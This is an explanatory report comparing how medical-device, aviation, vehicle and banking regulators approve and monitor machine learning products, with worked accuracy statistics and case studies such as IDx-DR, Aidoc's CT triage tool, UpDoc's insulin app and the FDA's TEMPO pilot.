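# How medical, aviation, financial and vehicle regulators have approved and monitored machine learning products

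## What the four kinds of regulator can do, and what machine learning changes

Machine learning products rely partly on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Software that marks possible tumours on a scan, steers a car or scores loan applicants can be such a product. Regulators have been deciding on these products for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 medical devices that use artificial intelligence, the earliest in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

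Medical, aviation, financial and vehicle regulators have mostly approved and monitored machine learning products under laws written with other technology in mind. Those laws set up four different arrangements. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft decide whether to approve a product before it is sold. European vehicle authorities approve each vehicle model based on tests by laboratories they have chosen. The US vehicle regulator lets makers certify their own cars and acts afterwards. Bank supervisors generally inspect the firms that use models rather than approving the models themselves.

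### Permission before sale: medical devices and aircraft

Premarket authorization is the permission a maker needs from a regulator before selling a product. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the route for a US medical device depends on its risk and on what is already on the market. High-risk devices, such as those that sustain life, need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective on its own merits. Most others go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, its maker can use the De Novo route, and the new device can then serve as a predicate for later ones. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review.

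The maker of a new blood-pressure monitor states its intended use, which is the purpose of the product and determines how the FDA will regulate it. The maker then picks an existing monitor as the predicate, runs the tests and sends the FDA a 510(k) submission. The average length of these submissions has more than doubled since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The FDA reviews the results of companies' tests and does not test products itself.

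If the monitor later proves faulty, the company proposes a recall strategy. The FDA reviews the strategy, grades the hazard and checks that the recall works. The agency can also move a whole type of device into the high-risk class. Since 1976 it has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 1,477 of them since 2012.

Aircraft regulators are much more closely involved with the product. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes the process at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The designer and the agency start from the requirements in force on the date of application and agree on a programme that sets out how the designer will show compliance with each one. The designer then carries out analysis, simulation, flight tests and ground tests, including bird strike tests. The agency's experts review documents and witness tests, more or less closely depending on the risk. The agency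 allows five years for a large aircraft and can extend that period.

Certification can take longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX 7 in August 2026 after "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). The review took that long partly because of two crashes of the larger MAX 8, which killed 346 people (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026). Before approving the MAX 7, the FAA made Boeing update the flight-control software and crew alerts and redesign the engine anti-ice system. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October, after nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours (Haynes, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, 2026).

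Even so, the FAA relies on the firm. A unit inside Boeing, acting for the agency, issues the certificate that each finished plane needs. The FAA withdrew that authority for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It fully restored it only in July 2026, after eight months in which Boeing's inspections and the agency's own produced comparable findings (FAA, 2026).

The FAA keeps strong powers over planes already in service. It can issue *airworthiness directives*, which are legally enforceable rules to correct an unsafe condition. After an engine and its pylon came off an MD-11 during takeoff in late 2025, the FAA barred every aircraft of that model from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any necessary repairs.

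### Type approval: vehicles in the European Union

Type approval is a public authority's permission to sell a vehicle model or component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the maker of a new headlamp, for example, applies to one authority in one member state, and the approval is valid across the Union. If that authority refuses, the maker cannot apply for the same headlamp in another member state.

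The maker supplies a folder of technical information and some sample lamps. A "technical service", usually a laboratory that the authority has designated, runs the tests. Where the rules give a range of test conditions, the laboratory may choose any value in the range, which makes it harder to design a lamp for one known test. The authority and the laboratory can also get whatever access to a vehicle's software and algorithms they consider necessary. The authority must refuse a product that meets the technical rules if it finds that the product still presents a serious risk to safety.

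After approval, the authority samples production at least once every three years, unless a more specific rule sets another interval, and the maker has to report any change to the recorded details. If a product turns out to be dangerous, national authorities can order a correction. If that fails or the danger is urgent, they can halt sales or recall the product.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which covers the Tesla driver assistance system that the RDW approved in 2026.

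### Self-certification: vehicles in the United States

An American carmaker needs no such approval. It declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, of which there are more than 60, and starts selling. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) gives the example of the crash protection standard, which limits the injury readings, such as chest compression, on a belted dummy in a crash at up to 35 miles per hour. The carmaker may rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead of running that crash, provided that it takes reasonable care and the car would pass if NHTSA ran the test.

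NHTSA does run some tests itself. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, explains that the office buys new cars from dealers, to get the same cars customers would, and sends them to contractor laboratories for testing. An apparent failure leads to an investigation and possibly a recall. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes how the agency also reviews drivers' complaints for signs of defects that no standard covers. The maker can start a recall itself, or NHTSA can order one.

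This system relies on makers to certify their own cars, even some that NHTSA cannot test using its published procedure. In the test for electronic stability control, for example, a machine turns the steering wheel in a set pattern, which is impossible in a car without a steering wheel. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a maker could not certify a car that the agency was unable to test. In December 2020 it reversed that position and said that a maker could certify such a car if it acted in good faith and with reasonable care. NHTSA said that it could still enforce the standards.

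### Supervision of the firm: banks

A US bank generally does not need permission to start using a credit-scoring model. Supervisors instead look at whether the bank manages its models competently. In model risk management, as this work is usually called, the bank keeps an inventory of its models, tests them, has people who did not build them review them, and monitors their performance. For a model that scores car-loan applicants, this would include comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults.

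Examiners read the resulting records and question the staff. Supervisors have no approval to withdraw, but they can order a bank to end a practice they judge unsafe or unsound. How strictly they supervise models in particular is less certain, because the current US guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards.

| | When the regulator acts | Who runs the tests | What the regulator sees | How it can stop a product |
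| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices (US) | Before sale, for most devices above the lowest risk; again if a fault appears | The maker | The maker's file of test results | Refuse authorization; oversee a recall; reclassify the device type |
| Aircraft | Before the type enters service, then during production and use | The maker, with officials witnessing some tests | Designs, safety analyses, test results, the factory | Withhold the certificate; ground the type |
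| Vehicles (EU) | Before sale, then by sampling production | Laboratories that the authority designates | The maker's folder, the laboratory's results, software where needed | Refuse or withdraw approval; halt sales; recall |
| Vehicles (US) | After sale | The maker, by its own methods; later NHTSA's contractors, on some models | Results from cars it bought; complaints | Order a recall |
| Banks (US) | Throughout, by examining the firm | The bank, with reviewers independent of the developers | The bank's own records on its models | Order the bank to end an unsafe practice |

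### How developers train and test a model

A developer starts with a model, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a set of examples with known answers, called training data. The examples might be chest X-rays that radiologists have marked as showing pneumonia or not. A training program runs the model on the examples, measures how far its outputs are from the known answers, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

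The finished model may do better on those X-rays than on others, because it has partly fitted details specific to them. So the developer measures it on test data, which are examples kept out of training. The developer can easily get a score that is too high, either because images of the same patient end up in both the training and test data, or by trying fifty versions and keeping the one with the best test score.

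The two most important measures of a yes-or-no diagnosis are sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Suppose a hospital tries the model on 100 patients, of whom 20 have pneumonia. The model flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 72 of the other 80 and wrongly flags 8, so its specificity is also 90%. The sensitivity figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 patients, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The developer can usually raise either measure, while lowering the other, by changing how suspicious an image must look before the model flags it.

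Most products that regulators have authorized use a locked model, one whose parameters change only when the maker releases a new version. A locked model's error rate may still change because of drift, which is a change in the model's inputs or surroundings after release. For example, a hospital may buy a different scanner, or a new disease may appear that looks like pneumonia on an X-ray.

### Where learned products strain the rules

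The most basic difficulty is that nobody has written down what a machine learning product will do. Aircraft certification relies on a list of requirements and a means of showing that the design meets each one. For ordinary flight software, engineers can specify the correct response to each condition, and a reviewer can trace every line of code to the requirement it serves. For a pedestrian detector, an engineer can write "detect pedestrians" but can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why the developer used training. A European official who uses the legal right to see the software will find a very large set of numbers, and can't tell by inspecting them how the detector will behave on a wet street at night.

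A regulator that only tests outcomes is less affected by this, but for a learned model it still needs many more test cases, and needs to know how the maker chose them. A crash standard limits the force on a dummy's chest, whatever is inside the car. The crash test covers very few conditions, but engineers can use physics to reason from those few to the rest. Good results from a learned model on one set of images are weaker evidence about how it will perform on images that look only slightly different to a person.

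A model's performance also depends on the population it is used on, whereas a headlamp approved in the Netherlands is just as bright in Portugal. Suppose a clinic uses the pneumonia model to screen 1,000 people, of whom 20 are ill. If sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the hospital, the model again catches 18 of the ill, but it wrongly flags 98 healthy people instead of 8. The share of alarms that are right falls from about two in three to fewer than one in six. Sensitivity and specificity may well differ too, since people at a screening tend to have earlier and fainter disease. An agency that relies on the maker's tests, as the FDA does, therefore also relies on the maker's choice of patients. A bank examiner is better placed, because the bank can check its model against its own borrowers.

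The pace of change is another difficulty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, while makers of AI devices expect to keep changing theirs. A significant change to a medical device generally requires another submission. In Europe, the vehicle authority decides whether a change needs only new paperwork, new tests or a whole new approval. These rules work for a headlamp that changes every few years, but much less well for a model that its maker wants to retrain every month. Retraining is often the best remedy for drift, so a rule that discourages updates can leave a worse product in use. One way around this, allowed by US law since 2022, is the predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA authorizes a list of future changes in advance.

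Regulators meet these difficulties in roughly the following order. They decide whether a product needs permission and by which route, then judge the evidence, which looks very different for a scan reader, a car, an aircraft and a credit model. They decide which later changes need a new review, then monitor the product in use and make the firm correct it when something goes wrong. Each of these tasks takes staff, tools and money. Readers need to understand this experience before they can ask how much of it applies to general-purpose AI, which has no single intended use to test against.

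## Deciding whether a product needs permission, and by which route

Apple and Whoop both sell wrist-worn sensors that give users information about their blood pressure. Apple sought FDA permission to warn users of possible hypertension and received 510(k) clearance in September 2025, as recorded in the FDA's list *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Whoop offered blood pressure estimates without seeking permission. The FDA sent it a warning letter in July 2025, arguing that such an estimate is inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension. The agency dropped the letter in June 2026, after Whoop changed the feature to meet the rules for wellness products, as Reuters reported in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (2026).

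Apple therefore had to give the FDA evidence about its alerts, and Whoop did not. Apple also has continuing duties, such as reporting serious malfunctions, that do not apply to a wellness product. Most of what a regulator can later demand depends on this first decision.

### Intended use, and the software that Congress excluded

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease (the full definition is somewhat wider). The FDA judges intent from the label, the advertising and the design, so a maker can sometimes move a product in or out of scope by changing a few sentences, without changing the model. This approach makes some sense because claims affect what people do, but it only works if users believe the label. For example, someone who reads that a number is for fitness is less likely to stop taking their pills because of it.

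In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition altogether. The exclusion that matters most for machine learning covers some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a sensor such as a heart monitor.
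- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's drug list, warns of an interaction and cites the guideline would normally be excluded. A program that finds pneumonia on X-rays fails the first condition, however well it explains its results. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list, of which 1,230 are in radiology. One reason is probably that image software is always in scope, while a lot of software that works on text and records is not.

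The fourth condition, that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, is hard for learned models to meet because a doctor can't check a few million parameters as they would a guideline. A language model can also write a plausible rationale that has little to do with how it produced its answer, and a doctor who reviews that rationale has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

In 2022 the FDA said that software giving one specific answer, rather than a list of options, generally fell outside the exclusion. It eased that position in January 2026, as part of a wider relaxation for digital health described in KFF Health News's *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices*. The agency said it would not enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.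 This is enforcement discretion, in which a regulator chooses not to enforce a requirement that legally applies. The FDA can make such a change quickly because no law has to be amended, and its later leadership can reverse it just as quickly.

### Three routes, one of which nearly everyone takes

Software that counts as a device can go through a 510(k) if it is substantially equivalent to a predicate. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), this means it must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. If the risk is low enough, the maker can use the De Novo route, either after failing this test or without trying a 510(k) first. Full approval requires dedicated clinical investigations, and a panel of outside experts reviews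 the first device of each kind.

The company also sorted the FDA's own downloadable file by submission number, which shows the route each device took. On 5 September 2026 the file had 1,614 entries:

| Route | Entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Full premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

The proportions have barely changed. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) counted 1,247 entries in July 2025, of which 1,195 were 510(k) clearances, 36 were De Novo authorizations and 16 were full approvals. Of the 367 entries the FDA added in the fourteen months before that count, 358 were 510(k) clearances.

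These figures only approximate the number of AI devices on the market. The FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also counts authorizations, and a product can have several. Galileo CDS's GBrain MRI, for example, appears in April 2025 and again in August. One academic review that IntuitionLabs cites found that 1,016 authorizations up to 2024 covered only 736 different devices. The list does not yet identify products built on large language models. Mesko states that the FDA has authorized none, but UpDoc's voice agent, cleared in 2025, appears to be an exception.

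### Chains of predicates

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading the image. Nothing like it was on the market, so it went through De Novo. In 2020 a competitor, EyeArt, got a 510(k) clearance with IDx-DR as its predicate. A third company can now use EyeArt as its predicate, and so on. Lenz points out that developers use the FDA's list either to find a suitable predicate or to establish that there isn't one.

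Critics object that each device only has to match the one before it. Suppose the first device in a chain catches 90 of every 100 cases, and each new device passes if it catches at most three fewer than its predicate. After four more clearances, a device that catches 78 could be on sale without anyone having decided that 78 was good enough. In practice, the FDA does not apply one fixed margin to every device. Its reviewers also see the actual performance figures, which would make such a decline easier to notice.

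For machine learning, changes in what the software does from one device to the next are probably the bigger worry. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of recently cleared products in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). More than a third of the products descended from a predicate with no machine learning. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain. Comparing a new product with a conventional image viewer can show that it displays scans properly, but provides very little evidence of whether a learned component finds tumours.

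The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, went further in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It concluded that a process built on equivalence could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, and it recommended replacing the process, which the FDA declined to do. Defenders of the process say that reviewers can demand performance data, including clinical data, whenever the technology differs, and that a device with a new intended use cannot claim equivalence to an older one. The FDA also sets special rules for each new De Novo category, which later devices in the category must meet. The rules for IDx-DR's category require clinical performance data, so EyeArt could not be cleared on resemblance alone. The agency can also stop makers from using a bad predicate.

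Comparing a new device with an earlier one works best when the first device in the chain was seriously tested for the same task, and is much weaker when that first device did something else. The share of 510(k) clearances on the FDA's list does not show how many devices fall into each group.

### TEMPO: selling first and applying later

Since 2026 a few selected manufacturers have had another option, the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which lets them offer a device to patients before the FDA has authorized it. The founding notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), ties the pilot to ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for managing chronic disease according to whether patients' health improves. The FDA expects to take up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four areas: early risk factors such as high blood pressure and prediabetes;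 established diabetes, kidney disease and cardiovascular disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety.

The FDA announced the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Three more had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The details below also draw on reports by MedTech Dive and Medical Device Developments, and on *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* in Fierce Healthcare.

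| Company and product | What it does | Limits on who may use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Combines glucose readings with AI guidance; helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | No listed contraindications |
| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs | Stage 2 hypertension at the start; not for patients with heart failure, pregnancy or active cancer, among others |
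| Limbic, Unpacked | Delivers 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone through an AI voice agent, with clinician oversight | Significant depression or anxiety; English speakers; several excluded conditions |
| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | Supports therapy or medication through a smartphone app | Adults 22 and older; not for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or PTSD |

For these companies, the FDA intends not to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorization and the rules for investigational devices, which normally govern testing unauthorized products on patients. Makers can also ask the FDA to waive the rules on informed consent and ethics board review. The waivers apply only to care that the maker expects ACCESS to cover. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that a company selling the same device to other patients would still need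 authorization.

In return, companies must collect data on how their devices perform in ordinary care and share them with the FDA. The agency suggests interim reports, perhaps every six months, on injuries, new risks and progress. It also expects each company to use the data to apply for normal authorization, on a timetable they discuss together. Taking part does not guarantee that the FDA will grant it.

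When screening applicants, the FDA looks for products without a potential for serious risk and asks for data showing that the device is adequately safe and that patients can reasonably expect some benefit. This is a much lower standard than authorization requires. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

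Whether this is a good trade depends on the data. People often enrol in a blood pressure or depression programme when they are at their worst, and many would improve anyway. To measure what the software adds, a company needs a comparison with similar patients who did not use it. In its notice, the FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not list a comparison group. The consultancy Innolitics notes in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that the participants other than Limbic have published little about their study designs. If the studies lack a good comparison, the FDA will finish the pilot knowing a lot about injuries and usage but little about benefit.

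The pilot's appeal was also unclear at first. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), a law firm's commentary, criticized the FDA for giving few concrete details of what participants would gain. The gain now looks substantial for companies like Limbic, since they get Medicare patients and payment while the FDA still has no formal guidance on generative AI devices.

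### Cars: permission only for an unusual body

A US carmaker that meets the federal safety standards can add an automated driving system without NHTSA's permission. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection, and none requires a test of how well software drives. Waymo put its system into Jaguar cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals, so it needed no federal exemption to carry passengers without a human driver.

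Nuro needed an exemption from federal vehicle safety standards because its R2 delivery vehicle, which carried no people, lacked the required mirrors and windshield. In February 2020 NHTSA exempted up to 5,000 vehicles over two years from those requirements and from part of the backup camera rule. The agency attached conditions, including reports on how the automated driving system operated. It could impose them because the R2 needed an exemption. If Nuro had fitted mirrors and a windshield, even though the vehicle had no use for them, it could have put the same software on the road without those conditions.

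Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. In 2022 the company itself certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the basis for that claim. The inquiry stayed open until August 2025, when NHTSA closed it and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration use. Zoox agreed to remove its statements that the vehicles complied.

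States partly fill the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the vehicles to the public. A robotaxi company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, even though the national safety regulator may never have approved anything. Other states require much less.

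### What the driver assistance label changes

California requires those permits for automated driving, in which the system drives without supervision under stated conditions, but not for driver assistance, in which a human must supervise throughout. A system limited to fewer roads can therefore need a permit when a less limited one does not. Mercedes-Benz needed a state permit in 2023 for Drive Pilot, which let the driver look away but drove only on certain highways, in traffic at up to 40 miles per hour. Tesla needed none for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also operates on city streets, because the driver must keep watching.

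There is a real safety argument for this. An attentive driver can catch the software's mistakes, so the software alone does not have to be as good. But the label also shifts work and blame to the driver, who has to notice a mistake, often within a second or two, after perhaps hours in which the car made none. If the driver fails, the maker can point out that supervision was the driver's job. The maker also does not have to show in advance that the software can drive safely by itself.

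In Europe, a product with the same label still needs permission. The RDW had to approve Tesla's system before sale, using the Article 39 procedure in the EU regulation, which is for technology that existing rules do not cover. The RDW still judged the product as driver assistance, so the evidence had to cover the software and driver together. A system that drives well enough for people to stop paying attention could perform worse with a driver than a less capable system would.

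### Products that slip past the first question

The rules on which products need permission worked badly for sepsis prediction, because a widely used model went unreviewed for years while a newer competitor had to go through review. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, included a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it without any FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) then tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The FDA said in 2022 that it regards software of this type as a device, and in 2024 it authorized a different company's sepsis tool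 through De Novo.

Regulators see even less of the tools that hospitals build for their own patients. Because the hospital isn't selling the tool, it usually has no submission to make, and no outside regulator learns how many such tools exist or how well they work. Some hospitals test their tools carefully, but a regulator has no way of knowing which hospitals do. This seems to me a worse problem than any individual bad model.

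Health chatbots raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Someone with depression can talk to a general-purpose chatbot about it every night, and the company can say it never intended the product as treatment. In a paper for its digital health advisory committee, the FDA noted that mental health chatbots may engage with users with or without a clinician's oversight, and that this creates new risks. MedTech Dive reported that patient groups have asked the agency for broader oversight. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, but said it was not proposing a policy change. US bank supervisors have also put off the question by leaving generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models.

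For now, Limbic has to exclude certain patients, arrange clinician oversight and report what happens to the people who use its voice agent. The FDA requires none of this from a company whose general chatbot has similar conversations with far more people, as long as the company does not call the conversations therapy.

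## Judging the evidence for a medical product

The FDA has accepted widely varying amounts of evidence for medical products. It authorized an eye test after a trial with 900 patients, cleared a tool that alerts radiologists to urgent scans after a test on stored images, and cleared an insulin app without clinical testing. Some of this variation makes sense, because a mistake matters less if someone is likely to catch it. But the files on these three products show that reviewers can test a product carefully and still leave out the part most likely to go wrong.

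### IDx-DR: a trial in ordinary clinics

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A clinic worker photographs both eyes and sends the pictures to the company's server. The software then reports that the patient has more than mild retinopathy, that the patient does not, or that the pictures are too poor to judge. No doctor is involved, so nobody can notice a wrong answer at the time.

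The company ran a prospective trial, in which researchers recruit and test patients as they come in instead of looking back at old records. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The photographers had to attest that they had never photographed eyes before, and they got four hours of training and none afterward. Using novices was a good choice because the software's accuracy depends on the quality of its pictures, and a trial with expert photographers would have measured a performance that ordinary clinics could not match.

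At the same visit, a professional photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Three experts at a specialist reading centre graded these images by majority vote, without seeing the software's results, and the trial used their grade as the correct answer.

The trial's minimum scores, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. It passed only narrowly on sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could well be below the minimum.

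These results cover 819 patients. Eight of the 900 did not finish, and another 73 lacked a usable result from the software, the reading centre or both. Leaving such patients out can make a test look more accurate than it is, because diseased eyes may be harder to photograph. The summary therefore includes a worst case in which all 35 patients without an expert grade had the disease, which gives a sensitivity of 80.7%. The software rejected the pictures of the other 38, of whom 10 had the disease, about the same rate as among the rest of the patients. The label includes an instruction for clinics to retest patients at once if the software rejects their pictures.

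Most of the cases the software missed were less severe. It flagged every patient at level 43 or above on the standard severity scale, where level 35 counted as disease, but it missed 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. In a separate consistency check, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras. The result never changed for 23 of them and changed once for the other.

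The trial measured the software's accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. The FDA accepted accuracy as a substitute partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a patient whom the software misses may be caught at a later screening. It also took into account that a test in primary care could reach more people.

The FDA's rules for later devices of this type require makers to run clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, give confidence intervals, measure how much results vary between operators and cameras, and show that their operator training works. Makers must also warn clinics not to use the device to look for other diseases.

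Later makers did run trials. EyeArt's had 655 participants, according to Innolitics. The trial of a third product had 531, and Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* gives the required minimums as 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The minimum sensitivity was three percentage points lower than for IDx-DR, and critics of predicate chains worry about this kind of lowering of standards. But the product scored 93% and 91%, so measured performance has not declined, at least in this chain.

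### Aidoc: 11 findings on stored scans

Emergency departments typically read scans in the order they arrive, so a patient with a ruptured spleen may wait behind several people who are fine. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage checks CT scans and notifies a radiologist of findings that may be urgent. A radiologist still reads every scan.

In January 2026 the FDA cleared a version that looks for 11 new findings in the abdomen and pelvis, such as appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the spleen. With three earlier findings, the product covers 14 in total, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. Aidoc built it on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The predicate was Aidoc's own tool for detecting tears in the aorta, also built on a foundation model.

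Aidoc tested its product retrospectively on 1,769 stored scans from six US sites, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*. Each finding had a test set of 280 scans, about half of which showed the finding, and many scans were used for several findings. Three senior radiologists determined whether the findings were present.

The main goal, again set in advance, was an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the finding than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The software met the goal for all 11 findings, and its lowest AUC was 0.974, for small bowel obstruction. Aidoc reports an average sensitivity of 97% and an average specificity of 98%.

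Stored scans are weaker evidence than a prospective trial, but this matters less for Aidoc's product than it would have for IDx-DR. Trained technologists take CT scans, so there was no need to test whether beginners could take them. The choice of scans is a bigger concern. Aidoc's test scans differed from its training scans in time or in hospital, so some could have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. Performance could be lower at a hospital with different scanners and patients.

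The test also provides little evidence on whether the product serves its purpose, which is to get urgent patients seen sooner. Aidoc reported that the software took 45 seconds on average to send a notification, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate. The company argued that both times are short enough to give the same benefit. It did not report whether radiologists opened the flagged scans earlier, or what happened to the patients who then waited longer.

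### How many flags would be false

As with the pneumonia model, more of the flags will be false where disease is rarer, and Aidoc's test sets contained far more disease than a hospital would see. With a prevalence of p, meaning the share of scans that show a finding, the share of flags that are correct is:

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans, of which 2% show appendicitis. At 97% sensitivity, the software flags 194 of the 200 scans that show it. At 98% specificity, it also flags 196 of the 9,800 that do not, so about half of the flags are false. In a test set where half the scans show appendicitis, only about 2% of the flags would be false.

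That is for one finding, and the product looks for 14. If each has a specificity of 98% and the errors are independent, the probability that a normal scan passes all 14 checks is 0.98 to the power of 14, or about 0.75. So about a quarter of normal scans would get at least one false flag. The specificities that Aidoc published for the 11 new findings alone multiply to about 0.76, which is nearly the same result.

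The errors are probably not independent. An unusual scan, perhaps of someone who has had major surgery, might set off several false flags at once. The average number of false flags per normal scan would still be 0.28, but they would fall on fewer scans. At the extreme, if all 14 checks raised false flags on the same scans, only 2% of normal scans would get one. Aidoc could measure the actual percentage by running all 14 checks on one large set of ordinary scans, but the public summary reports each finding separately.

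Specificity could also be higher in practice than in the test. Many of the test scans without a given finding showed some other disease, which probably made them harder to classify correctly as negative than typical scans. Aidoc claims the product gives about a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition tools.

Even so, false flags matter more when a tool looks for many things. Suppose 20 of a hospital's next 100 scans show one of the 14 findings. Based on the independent estimate, the software would flag almost all of those 20 and about 20 of the other 80. The radiologist would then have about 40 scans marked urgent, about half of them wrongly, which is much less helpful than the accuracy figures suggest. Reviewers could ask makers of such products to report the share of normal scans that get any false flag, since radiologists would experience that rate in practice.

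The software can be set to raise fewer alarms. Aidoc tested four extra settings for each finding. At the strictest setting for kidney stones, the software made no false flags in the test but caught only 88% of the stones. At the most sensitive setting for pelvic fractures, it caught 98.6% of fractures, with a specificity of 87.6%. A busy emergency department and a quiet clinic might reasonably choose different settings, so the software's performance for patients depends partly on a decision made after clearance.

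### UpDoc: a tested calculator with a less tested conversation

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms, by voice, text or keypad. One part of the software handles the conversation, and another computes the next dose from the clinician's rule.

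The dose calculation is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The app cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance as the first for medical software that uses "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's public documents never mention a language model, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that they identify neither the model nor its version. Innolitics was unsure at first whether the announcement referred to the device cleared in December 2025. The law firm Steptoe treats the announced product and that device as the same.

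UpDoc tested its software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. The summary published with the FDA's (2025) clearance letter states that "No clinical testing was performed." In the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, reviewers call the usability results adequate but do not report how many participants there were or how often they made mistakes.

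There is a decent argument for this. The predicate, d-Nav, also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Engineers can check a fixed formula directly, including at its limits, and a clinical trial would add little to those checks. The clinician also stays in charge of the treatment plan.

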